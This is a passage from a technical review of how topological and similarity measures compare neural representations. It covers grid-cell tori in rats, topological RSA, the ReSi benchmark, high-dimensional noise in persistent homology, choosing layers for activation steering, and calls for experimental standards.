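They then tested whether a cell's firing depends more on position on the torus or on the rat's position in the room. To keep the comparison fair, they decoded the torus position without the cell in question and with coordinates from a different environment. In the open room, five of the six modules carried more information per spike about position on the torus than about position in the room. On a running track, four did.

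The torus position has an advantage because it comes from other cells at the same moment, so it includes any mistake the rat's brain makes about where the animal is, while the cameras record only the true position. The result therefore shows that the cells follow a shared internal signal more closely than they follow the rat's position in the room, as they should in an attractor network.

### The same torus on a track and in sleep

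Because the cells of a module fire in matching hexagonal patterns, a torus in the open room is almost mathematically guaranteed. The prediction could more easily fail when the pattern breaks down or the animal isn't moving, and Gardner and colleagues tested both situations. On an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, the firing places no longer formed a regular grid. While sleeping in a box, the rats had no changing position to represent.

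Two neural networks can receive the same inputs, but their neurons don't correspond. Across these conditions, the cells are the same but the moments in one session have no counterparts in another, so we can pair the two tori by cell and measure how far each cell's preferred position moves. The origin and axes of the angles are arbitrary, so Gardner and colleagues aligned them first. Because the alignment moves all the cells together, it can't make dozens of unrelated positions agree.

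The following table compares each condition with the open room. The distance is in degrees on the torus, where two positions can be at most about 255 degrees apart, and the correlation is between maps of each cell's firing across the torus.

| Condition | Modules with a torus | Distance between a cell's positions | Correlation of firing maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | 6 of 6 | 31.5° | 0.79 |
| REM sleep | 5 of 6 | 31.5° | 0.80 |
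| Slow-wave sleep | 4 of 6 | 29.8° | 0.83 |
| Cells shuffled | – | about 136° | 0.01 |

The averages for sleep include only the modules that had a torus. One of the others had only 72 cells and showed no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because there were too few cells. In the remaining module, all 111 cells together gave no torus in slow-wave sleep, but the 69 that tend to fire in bursts did when analysed alone. A missing loop in a barcode can thus mean that the cloud mixes cells with different roles. The same problem arises in artificial networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoided it in their addition networks by first sorting the neurons by frequency.

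The torus also appears in other animals and with other recording methods. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports it in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, using electrical recordings and calcium imaging, which detects activity by light. The mice could move only forwards or backwards along a virtual track, yet their grid cell activity still lay on a two-dimensional surface. Changing the contrast of the virtual scene, or how far it moved with each turn of the wheel, affected how the torus lined up with the track.

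### What a predicted shape adds

A high similarity score, such as 0.8 between a rat's brain and a simulated network, is compatible with many accounts of what the two representations have in common, and it doesn't show how either relates to behaviour. The attractor theory made more specific predictions, any of which could have proved false. It predicted that the activity would form a torus, that each cell would fire at one position on it, and that the cells would keep the same arrangement in every environment and in sleep. The coordinates also connect the shape to behaviour, since each point on the torus corresponds to a set of places in the room.

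The shape alone still doesn't identify the mechanism. Gardner and colleagues ran the same analysis on two simulated attractor networks, a sheet of 56 by 44 cells that only inhibit one another and a smaller network whose connections already formed a torus. Both gave barcodes like those of the rats, including the extra short bars, so this unpaired comparison between brains and artificial networks couldn't determine which of the two wiring schemes the brain uses. Feedforward models can also produce a torus.

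Grid cells keep their positions on the torus across environments and in sleep, which is evidence against a purely feedforward explanation. Place cells, which also respond to location, change how they fire together under these conditions. If grid cells depended on such signals for their pattern, their positions on the torus should change too. Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections within the grid-cell network keep the torus rigid, but they don't rule out feedforward mechanisms working alongside those connections.

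Neural oscillations may also contribute to the torus. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) analysed real data and a simple model and found that oscillations play a key role in its appearance. Moving spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus, so it doesn't depend on very precise timing. But if it depends partly on oscillations, its presence in a barcode doesn't directly show how the cells are wired.

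All of this evidence comes from recordings. To show that the rat uses the torus to navigate, one would have to move the activity to a different position on the torus and see whether the rat behaved as if it were somewhere else.

### Flattening the small and large distances

Few brain areas have a predicted shape as definite as a torus. For the visual system, researchers usually use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of distances between responses to the same images. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) proposed a topological version, tRSA, in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. It keeps the pairing of images but discards some of the distance information.

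They argue that the smallest and largest distances are not very informative. Differences among small distances may be mostly measurement noise. Once a brain can tell two images apart perfectly, moving their responses further apart gains nothing. Large distances may also vary between people who process images alike, because things that don't belong together can be separated in many ways, while things that do must be in one place. This reasoning conflicts with centered kernel alignment, in which a few directions of large variance dominate.

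The method uses a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$. It replaces each distance $d$ by

$$\mathrm{GT}_{l,u}(d)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d\le l\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & \text{if } l<d<u\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } d\ge u\end{cases}$$

Every choice of thresholds gives a different measure. With $l$ at zero and $u$ at the largest distance, the table loses only its overall scale. When the two thresholds are nearly equal, the table records little more than whether two images are neighbours, the same information as in one step of a Vietoris-Rips filtration. Setting both thresholds low picks out the closest pairs, and setting both high picks out the most distant ones.

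Models A and B of the running example show how much the choice can matter. The table gives the original distances and the transformed distances for two settings.

| Pair | A | B | A, $l=1$, $u=2$ | B, $l=1$, $u=2$ | A, $l=3$, $u=4$ | B, $l=3$, $u=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a–c | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a–d | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b–c | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
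| b–d | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c–d | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two models is 0.65 for the original distances. It falls to −0.2 with the low thresholds, because the closest pair is a–b in one model and b–c in the other. It is 0.71 with the higher thresholds, which hide this change of grouping because a–b and b–c count as neighbours in both models and only b–d differs.

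tRSA compares labelled tables entry by entry at a single setting. Despite its name, it doesn't count holes, so it can't discover a loop that nobody expected, but it can test a prediction about which images should be neighbours. If a brain area represents the orientation of a striped pattern on a ring, persistent homology can detect the ring, while tRSA can check whether neighbouring orientations are next to each other on it. tRSA needs the same inputs in both conditions, so it couldn't have compared the sleeping rats with the waking ones.

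Lin and Kriegeskorte also define a version based on shortest paths. They link images whose distance is below $u$, use the transformed distances as the lengths of the links, and measure the shortest path between each pair of images. They illustrate this with 40 points along a figure of eight. In one variant the two strands meet at the crossing, which creates two holes, and in another they pass close by without touching, which leaves one. Adding a bent version of each variant gives four shapes. Ordinary distances group the shapes by whether they are bent, because joining the strands changes only a few distances slightly. Path lengths group them by whether the strands meet, because the crossing provides a shortcut between many pairs of points.

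The same sensitivity is a risk with real data, where one badly measured point between two strands could create a false shortcut. Lin and Kriegeskorte point out that path lengths also depend on which other images are in the experiment, so adding images can change the distance between two existing ones.

### Identifying brain regions

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether discarding distances helps to identify brain regions whose labels were already known. They took brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places, and studied eight regions, from the primary visual cortex to areas that respond to faces or scenes. For each region in one person, they computed the transformed table and compared it with each region's average table across the other 23 people. They then guessed that the region was the one with the closest average. Random guessing would be right one time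 in eight.

They grouped the possible thresholds into five zones and drew ten settings at random from each. To test differences between zones, they resampled both the people and the images, so the conclusions should hold for new people and new images.

| Zones compared | Result | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive | no significant difference | 0.434 |
| Topology-sensitive and closest pairs only | topology-sensitive better | 0.005 |
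| Geometry-sensitive and closest pairs only | geometry-sensitive better | 0.005 |
| Intermediate and closest pairs only | intermediate better | 0.045 |

The most accurate setting put the thresholds at the 40th and 65th percentiles of the distances. The 62 images form 1,891 pairs, so this setting keeps gradations for only about 470 of them and reduces the rest to 0 or 1. But many other settings did about as well, and choosing the best of many settings on the same data tends to overstate its accuracy.

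The middle of the distance range was therefore enough to identify a region, but discarding the rest did not significantly improve accuracy over standard RSA (P = 0.434). This doesn't show that the two approaches are equally accurate, because a study of 24 people could have missed a modest difference.

Lin and Kriegeskorte also replaced all distances with their ranks before applying the transform, so even the "geometry-sensitive" baseline measures used only the order of the distances. This common step makes regions and people easier to compare, but it means the experiment tested whether the full order of the distances is necessary, not whether their sizes carry useful information.

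### Identifying network layers under noise

The second test replaced people with ten copies of a convolutional image classifier, each trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs from a different random start. Each copy received the same 62 images as the people in the scanner, and the task was to identify a layer of one copy from the average tables of the others. Lin and Kriegeskorte then added increasing amounts of random noise to the distances.

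At low noise, topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive measures did not differ significantly. Once the noise reached 0.2 on the experiment's scale, the geometry-sensitive measures were significantly better. The best thresholds also kept more of the distances as the noise increased.

If discarding distances protected against noise, one would expect the opposite result. Neither test showed tRSA to be more robust than standard RSA, although Lin and Kriegeskorte call it "a more robust signature" in their summary. A likely reason for the loss is that noise averages out over many graded distances, while a threshold discards useful gradations. It may also matter that they added noise directly to the distances, so that at a given noise level small distances were no less reliable than large ones. Their argument for flattening small distances assumes that these are the unreliable ones. Adding noise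 to the activations before computing the distances would test that argument more fairly and be closer to what happens in a brain scan.

The transformed tables did have one advantage in showing the order of the layers. In Lin and Kriegeskorte's maps of the layers from all ten copies, ordinary distances put several layers in one cluster, whereas the transformed and path-based versions spread them out from early to late. The maps used the thresholds that had identified the layers best, so some of the clarity may come from that choice.

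Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological measures should not generally replace geometric ones in RSA. They recommend tRSA mainly for testing theories that predict which responses are neighbours but not the exact distances between them. Even then, topology can miss important differences that appear only in the distances. For example, a brain area might represent horizontal and vertical stripes more finely than slanted ones, as natural images would favour, but the orientations would still form a ring.

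The two tests matched regions to regions and layers to layers. They show that the measures can recognise the same stage of processing in another person or another copy of a network, but neither test compares a network with a brain. To do that, researchers could show several networks and a group of people the same images, then rank the networks by their similarity to the brain, once using all the distances and once using the transformed ones. If no network fully reproduces the brain's distances, the two rankings can differ, and a network that gets the neighbours right but the distances wrong would look better in the second.

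## How the measures fare where the right answer is known

Recovering a brain region's label or a layer's depth tests a measure against one kind of known answer. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark with six kinds and uses it to test 24 similarity measures. The benchmark covers 14 network architectures and seven datasets from three domains: networks that classify graph nodes, language models such as BERT, and image classifiers.

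### Six tests of similarity

Two of the tests use the models' predictions to determine the right answer. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models per dataset, differing only in random seed. If two of these models make different predictions, their representations should differ too. One test correlates the similarity of two models' representations with the difference in their accuracy, and the other correlates it with the difference in their individual outputs.

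In three more tests, the right answer comes from how the networks were trained. Networks are trained in groups of five, with the same treatment within each group, and a good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. The groups differ in the share of training labels that are random, how reliably an artificial clue in the input reveals the label, or how heavily the training data were augmented with altered copies. The sixth test checks whether similarity between layers of a single network falls as the layers get further apart.

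The three group tests use the area under a precision-recall curve as their score. The score is 1 if every pair from the same group has a higher similarity than every pair from different groups. Random guessing scores about the same as the fraction of pairs that are in the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five groups of five. The other tests use rank correlations.

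Only two of the 24 measures, the heat-based distance IMD and representation topology divergence (RTD), are topological, and only RTD uses persistent homology. The benchmark has no distance between persistence diagrams, so it doesn't test the bottleneck distance or PRESTO. It also lacks RTD-lite, normalized topological similarity (NTS) and the topological version of representational similarity analysis (RSA).

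The table gives the scores for one example from each domain, in the order graph, language, vision. The networks are GraphSAGE, BERT and ResNet-18.

| Test | RTD | IMD | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.37 / −0.06 / 0.17 | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.32 / −0.23 / 0.06 |
| Output difference | −0.14 / 0.33 / −0.18 | 0.29 / 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.44 / 0.12 |
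| Random labels | 0.59 / 0.27 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.48 / 0.75 |
| Artificial clues | 1.00 / 0.39 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.34 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.47 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 1.00 / 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.30 / 0.56 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.61 / 0.98 |
| Layer order | 0.98 / 0.39 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.54 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.97 |

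Centered kernel alignment (CKA) did better than RTD in ten of the 18 cases, worse in five and equally well in three. RTD did well on the graph network's augmentation groups and on the order of layers in the graph and image networks, but poorly on BERT.

The row for output differences matters most, because agreement with predictions was the main evidence for RTD. Barannikov and colleagues had found correlations above 0.93 between RTD and disagreement. Here the correlations are −0.14, 0.33 and −0.18, and RSA did better in all three domains. Since these networks differ only in their seed, this suggests that much of the earlier agreement came from steady trends such as increasing blur. But three examples are too few to be conclusive, and the tests other than layer order use only the last hidden layer.

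No measure ranked first on every test, architecture and dataset. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, was the best overall for images. Klabunde and colleagues report that topological measures as a group did worse than measures that align two point clouds, compare tables of similarities or compare neighbours. But only two topological measures were tested, which is few to judge by, and one of them, IMD, ignores the pairing of inputs that most of the other measures use. The success of Jaccard similarity suggests that which inputs lie close together can matter more than how far apart they are. NTS relies heavily on nearest-neighbour links, so it would be a natural measure to add to these tests.

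A sound measure can score low on a group test. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks performed as expected from their training, but two networks with the same performance can still represent the inputs differently.

### How noise hides a ring

The test shapes on which topological measures do best often have two or three dimensions, while a layer can have hundreds or thousands. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) show the effect of high dimension by placing a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space and adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to every coordinate. The circle is visible in a plot of the first two principal components, but no loop stands out in the persistence diagram computed from the Euclidean distances.

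To see why, let $x_i$ be a point on the circle and $\varepsilon_i$ its noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The squared distance between two noisy points is

$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+2\,(x_i-x_j)\cdot(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)+\lVert\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j\rVert^2$$

The middle term is zero on average. In the last term, each coordinate of $\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the sum over all coordinates averages $2d\sigma^2$. The expected squared distance is therefore

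$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+2d\sigma^2$$

The circle contributes between 0 and 4 to the squared distance between two points, while the noise adds the same amount for every pair. In 50 dimensions with $\sigma=0.25$, that amount is 6.25, so neighbours on the circle end up about 2.5 apart and opposite points about 3.2 apart, instead of 0 and 2.

In a clean, densely sampled circle, the loop appears near scale 0 and fills in at √3. If we replace both scales by their typical noisy values, the length of the loop's bar is roughly

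$$\sqrt{3+2d\sigma^2}-\sqrt{2d\sigma^2}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{2\sigma\sqrt{2d}}\quad\text{for large } d$$

The bar shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, but the standard deviation of a single distance stays close to $\sigma$. Eventually the real loop's bar is as short as the bars of loops that this random variation creates. The following table gives the estimates for $\sigma=0.25$.

| Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Distance at which the loop fills in | Length of the bar |
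|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 2.35 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.04 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 7.91 | 8.09 | 0.19 |

These are only estimates, because a real barcode depends on the unusually short and long distances as well as the typical ones. Simulations by Damrich and colleagues show an effect in the same direction. In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle, which fills the hole early. In 20 dimensions, the middle stays empty but the loop appears later. In 50 dimensions, the loop both appears and fills in later, and its point on the diagram can no longer be told apart from those of the accidental loops. Hiraoka and colleagues give a more general theory of the effect in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*.

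The stability theorem doesn't rule this out, because the distances between neighbours change by about 2.5, more than the length of the clean loop's bar.

A trained network normally gives the same vector each time it receives the same input, so its activations have no measurement noise. Input variation unrelated to the shape of interest takes the place of noise. In a set of rotated digits, for example, differences in handwriting move the points off the ring of angles. This variation is rarely equal in all directions, but the estimate depends only on its total, so $d\sigma^2$ can stand for its variance summed over all neurons. A wide layer is therefore a problem only if the unrelated variation is much larger in total than the variation around the ring.

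### Distances that use many routes

One remedy is to project the cloud onto a few principal components before computing the barcode. Hiraoka and colleagues propose a normalized version of this. Damrich and colleagues object that it requires knowing the true dimension of the data, and found that it worked less well than their own remedy. The grid-cell study projected onto six components because the theory of hexagonal firing predicted six. There is usually no such prediction for a language model's activations.

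Damrich and colleagues instead rely on nearest neighbours, which remain informative even when distances are nearly equal. They link each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and measure distances through the resulting graph. They use distances based on random walks, which depend on all the routes between two points, because shortest paths are vulnerable to false shortcuts.

The diffusion distance compares two walkers that start at points $i$ and $j$ and follow a random link at each step. If $P^t_{ik}$ is the probability that the walker from $i$ is at point $k$ after $t$ steps, $\deg(k)$ is the number of links at $k$, and $\mathrm{vol}$ is the sum of these numbers over all points, then

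$$d_{ij}(t)=\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}\,\sum_k\frac{(P^t_{ik}-P^t_{jk})^2}{\deg(k)}}$$

Two points in the same densely linked region send their walkers to much the same places, so the distance between them is small.

The effective resistance between $i$ and $j$ treats every link as a 1-ohm resistor. It equals the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from $i$ to $j$ and back, divided by $\mathrm{vol}$. Suppose two opposite points on a densely linked ring are 20 links apart, and the many parallel routes between them have a combined resistance of 0.2 ohms. Adding one stray link between the two points cuts the shortest path from 20 links to one, but lowers the resistance only to 0.17 ohms.

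In a large graph, the plain resistance approaches $1/\deg(i)+1/\deg(j)$, which says nothing about where the points are. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a corrected version that subtracts this local part, and they prove that it combines the diffusion distances at all but the shortest times:

$$d^{\text{eff}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}}\sum_{t=2}^{\infty}d_{ij}(t/2)^2$$

The user therefore doesn't have to choose a walking time. With this distance, the loop of the noisy circle in 50 dimensions stands out clearly again. Damrich and colleagues compared the Euclidean distance with twelve alternatives on synthetic shapes. They scored each by the gap between the bars of the real holes and the next longest bar. They also ran the comparison on measurements of gene activity in single cells, where the cell cycle should form a loop. The random-walk distances outperformed the other methods, including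 several designed to resist outliers.

The new distances depend on $k$ and, like the path lengths in topological RSA, on which other inputs are included. Bar lengths therefore no longer correspond to distances between activations. The formulas also require the graph to be connected, so well-separated clusters need separate treatment. These limits matter more for measuring how far apart two networks are than for finding a ring in one network. In any comparison, though, a representation may have a ring that its Euclidean barcode does not show, as the noisy circle did.

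### Choices that change a barcode

Even without noise, one network can yield many barcodes, depending on the choices made in the analysis. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) shows how classes form clusters across the layers of a classifier. It tracks only clusters, records the activations after each layer's nonlinear function, and repeats the analysis on ten samples of inputs to check that the results are stable. Tracking clusters suits the question of whether the network separates its classes, but it would miss a ring inside one class.

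Recording activations after the nonlinear function rather than before it can make a large difference. Consider two rings of radius 1 in the plane of two neurons, one centred at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1). Before a ReLU is applied, they have the same barcode. The ReLU leaves the first ring unchanged, because it has no negative values, but sends the second to a single point, because it has no positive values.

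A good reason to use the later values is that the next layer receives them. Athreya and Rosen give a weaker reason. They argue that the earlier values carry less topological information about the classes because they are only an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) of the previous layer. But the later values are computed from the earlier ones, so they can't contain any new information. The study of networks that add on a clock face used the earlier values, which was reasonable for finding out how each neuron combines its two inputs.

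Normalization can reverse a result. *ReSi* includes two measures that rotate one cloud to fit the other and record the remaining mismatch. They differ only in whether they first rescale both clouds to the same overall size. For the graph network, the correlation with output differences was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without. For BERT models trained on random labels, rescaling lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.49. Evidently, including the size of the activations can help or hurt a measure, depending on the setting.

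Other forms of normalization change the shape as well as the size. Dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation makes a long, flat ring round if its long and short axes line up with individual neurons, which can lengthen a short bar in the persistence barcode. Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors, so it merges two clusters that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. The number of sampled points also affects the length of the bar. In a ring of radius 1, the loop appears at a distance of 1 with six evenly spaced points and at 0.10 with sixty, and it disappears at 1.73 in both cases.

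With so many settings to try, the clearest barcode may be an accident unless the researcher fixed them in advance.

### Choosing where to steer a language model

The benchmark tests whether a score agrees with differences that already exist. A harder test is to predict the effect of changing a network, for example by activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour while it runs by adding a vector to the activations at one or more layers. The same steering method can help at one layer and harm at another, and *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) uses topology to choose the layer.

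They start from pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the answer that fits a target trait, such as conscientiousness, and the other with the opposite answer. The steering vector at a layer is the average difference between the two activations. For the score, they divide each neuron's values by their standard deviation and treat the differences as a point cloud $\Delta_l$, with one point for each pair. The score of layer $l$ is the total length of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, which is the sum of its finite cluster bars:

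$$s_l=\sum_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{MST}(\Delta_l)} w(e)$$

They steer at the layers with the highest scores. The score uses only the pairs already needed for the steering vector, so they don't have to try out the layers first.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this rule with three others. The first picks layers at random, and the second picks the layers where the two kinds of answer are easiest to separate. The third, LayerNavigator, scores layers by separability plus how consistently the differences point the same way. They used about 700 pairs for each of six traits and tested on 100 other examples. The table below gives the probability, in per cent, that a model assigns to the answer that fits the trait, averaged over steering at one, two and three layers at once.

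| Model | No steering | Random | Separability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 62.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
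| Average | 75.3 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 81.5 |

The standard score does better than LayerNavigator in seven of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, worse in seven and the same in one. The version in the last column, which first scales every difference to length 1, does better in ten, worse in four and the same in one. Its average lead over LayerNavigator is 2.7 points, but this falls to 0.5 without Qwen-3B.

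Nguyen and colleagues justify their method by arguing that LayerNavigator uses only the directions of the differences and ignores how widely the cloud extends. That argument is also hard to reconcile with the unit-length version doing best, since it discards the lengths too. This version's score is high when the differences point in many directions, which lowers a layer's score in LayerNavigator. Nguyen and colleagues' main theorem shows that their score and separability can rank layers in opposite orders, but not which order is better for steering.

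On Qwen-3B, the depth of the chosen layers may explain the gain. For conscientiousness, the unit-length version selected layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. The main comparison does not include a rule that always takes the last few layers. The spanning tree may also add little to a plain measure of spread. Distances tend to be nearly equal in high dimensions, and when they are, the tree's length is close to the typical distance times the number of links.

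Trying out layers still worked better than the standard score. W2S-Multi, which learns from the results of steering on labelled examples, averaged 81.3% against the standard score's 78.9%, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4.

Steering is an intervention, so these results are stronger evidence about behaviour than a correlation between two unaltered networks. They test whether the shape of a cloud predicts where an intervention will work, but not whether the shape itself makes a difference, because nobody changed the shape while keeping everything else fixed.

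The cloud's most obvious clusters show why that distinction matters. The answers are "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" fits the trait for half of the questions, so the differences form two groups according to which answer fits. In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, the longest link of the spanning tree divided the cloud into these two groups of 350 at all 32 layers. The split is clear and stable, but it reflects how the questions were written. It cancels out in the average, so it has no effect on the steering vector.

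### Can a shape explain what a network does?

Philosophers disagree about whether citing a topological property can explain anything without describing causes. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that it can. He adopts four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić: the system has the topological property, the fact to be explained holds, that fact would have been different if the property had been different, and citing the property answers the question that was asked.

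The third condition matters most. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but holding the needle in place wouldn't prevent one, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. One can similarly object that a persistent loop that accompanies good performance doesn't explain it unless the loop has a causal role.

Rabiza replies that a mathematical necessity can also support the third condition. His simplest example, taken from Christopher Olah, has two classes of numbers. Class A lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A hidden layer with a single unit and a steadily increasing activation function can stretch the number line but can't change the order of the points. Class A therefore stays between the two parts of B, and no single threshold separates the classes. With two hidden units, the network can bend the line in a plane and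 separate A from B. We can explain why the one-unit network fails without referring to its particular weights, because no choice of weights would have worked.

This is a real explanation, but Rabiza generalizes too far when he infers that data in $n$ dimensions always need at least $n+1$ hidden units. The argument depends on one class surrounding the other, and if the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, one unit is enough. A second unit makes success possible, but training may still fail. As Rabiza acknowledges, the causal and topological accounts coincide in this example because adding a unit changes both the mechanism and the available shapes.

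Most topological studies of trained networks have no such proof. Rabiza concedes that many base their explanations on correlation alone and that interventions are rare. One of his examples is a study that drew Mapper graphs of a text classifier's predictions. Documents from two newsgroups, one on atheism and one on religion, formed scattered, overlapping clusters, and the classifier often confused the two groups. The study suggested that documents in such regions are likely to be misclassified. But nobody changed the clusters to see whether the predictions would change, so Rabiza concludes that the third condition isn't met.

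His defence therefore works mainly for claims about what a network cannot do. Another such claim is that no continuous encoder can represent a ring on a line without error. Positive claims need more evidence, because a network can store angles on a ring without using the ring, and two networks can have representations of the same shape but work by different mechanisms.

Researchers could get the missing evidence by using RTD as a training loss to make a network lose a particular loop or merge two clusters, then seeing which outputs change. They would also need a control network whose distances changed by the same amount while its topology stayed the same. If only the first network's behaviour changed, the shape would meet the third condition.

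### Calls for experimental standards

Some of the difficulty lies in how the field runs its experiments. In *Position*, a paper on classification methods that use persistent homology, Castilla Rieso, Peltier and Carré (2026) argue that the field can't progress without shared standards. They call for a transparent, reproducible framework for processing data and evaluating performance. They object that researchers often don't explain clearly how they built their topological features. Many studies also omit tests of statistical significance, computing times, and checks for robustness to noise or missing data. Critics outside the field complain about its reliance on synthetic data.

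*Persistence Positional Encoding* (Heo, Kim and Yoo, 2026) notes that the released code for XPERT, a Transformer that classifies persistence diagrams, trains on all the data outside the test set and reports the highest test accuracy reached in any epoch. This in effect uses the test data to decide when to stop training, which makes the result look better than it would be on new data.

Heo and colleagues reran many methods on eight graph-classification datasets, using the same diagrams and splits for every method and choosing all settings on separate validation data. Three Transformers designed for persistence diagrams averaged 64.7%, 66.1% and 69.3% accuracy. A random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, did better using older, simpler summaries of the diagrams. It reached 71.2% on persistence landscapes and 71.7% on persistence images, which record a diagram on a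 grid. Heo and colleagues' own method came first with 73.2%, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking at the top.

Changing only how the points of a diagram are encoded moved the average accuracy by 5.5 to 6.5 points, while changing only the network that processes them moved it by 0.5 to 1.5. Earlier papers had changed both together, so readers couldn't tell which change had helped.

These experiments test graph classification, but comparisons of representations need the same controls. The code and trained models of *ReSi* are public, so researchers who propose a new topological measure can compare it with 24 others on tests they did not design.
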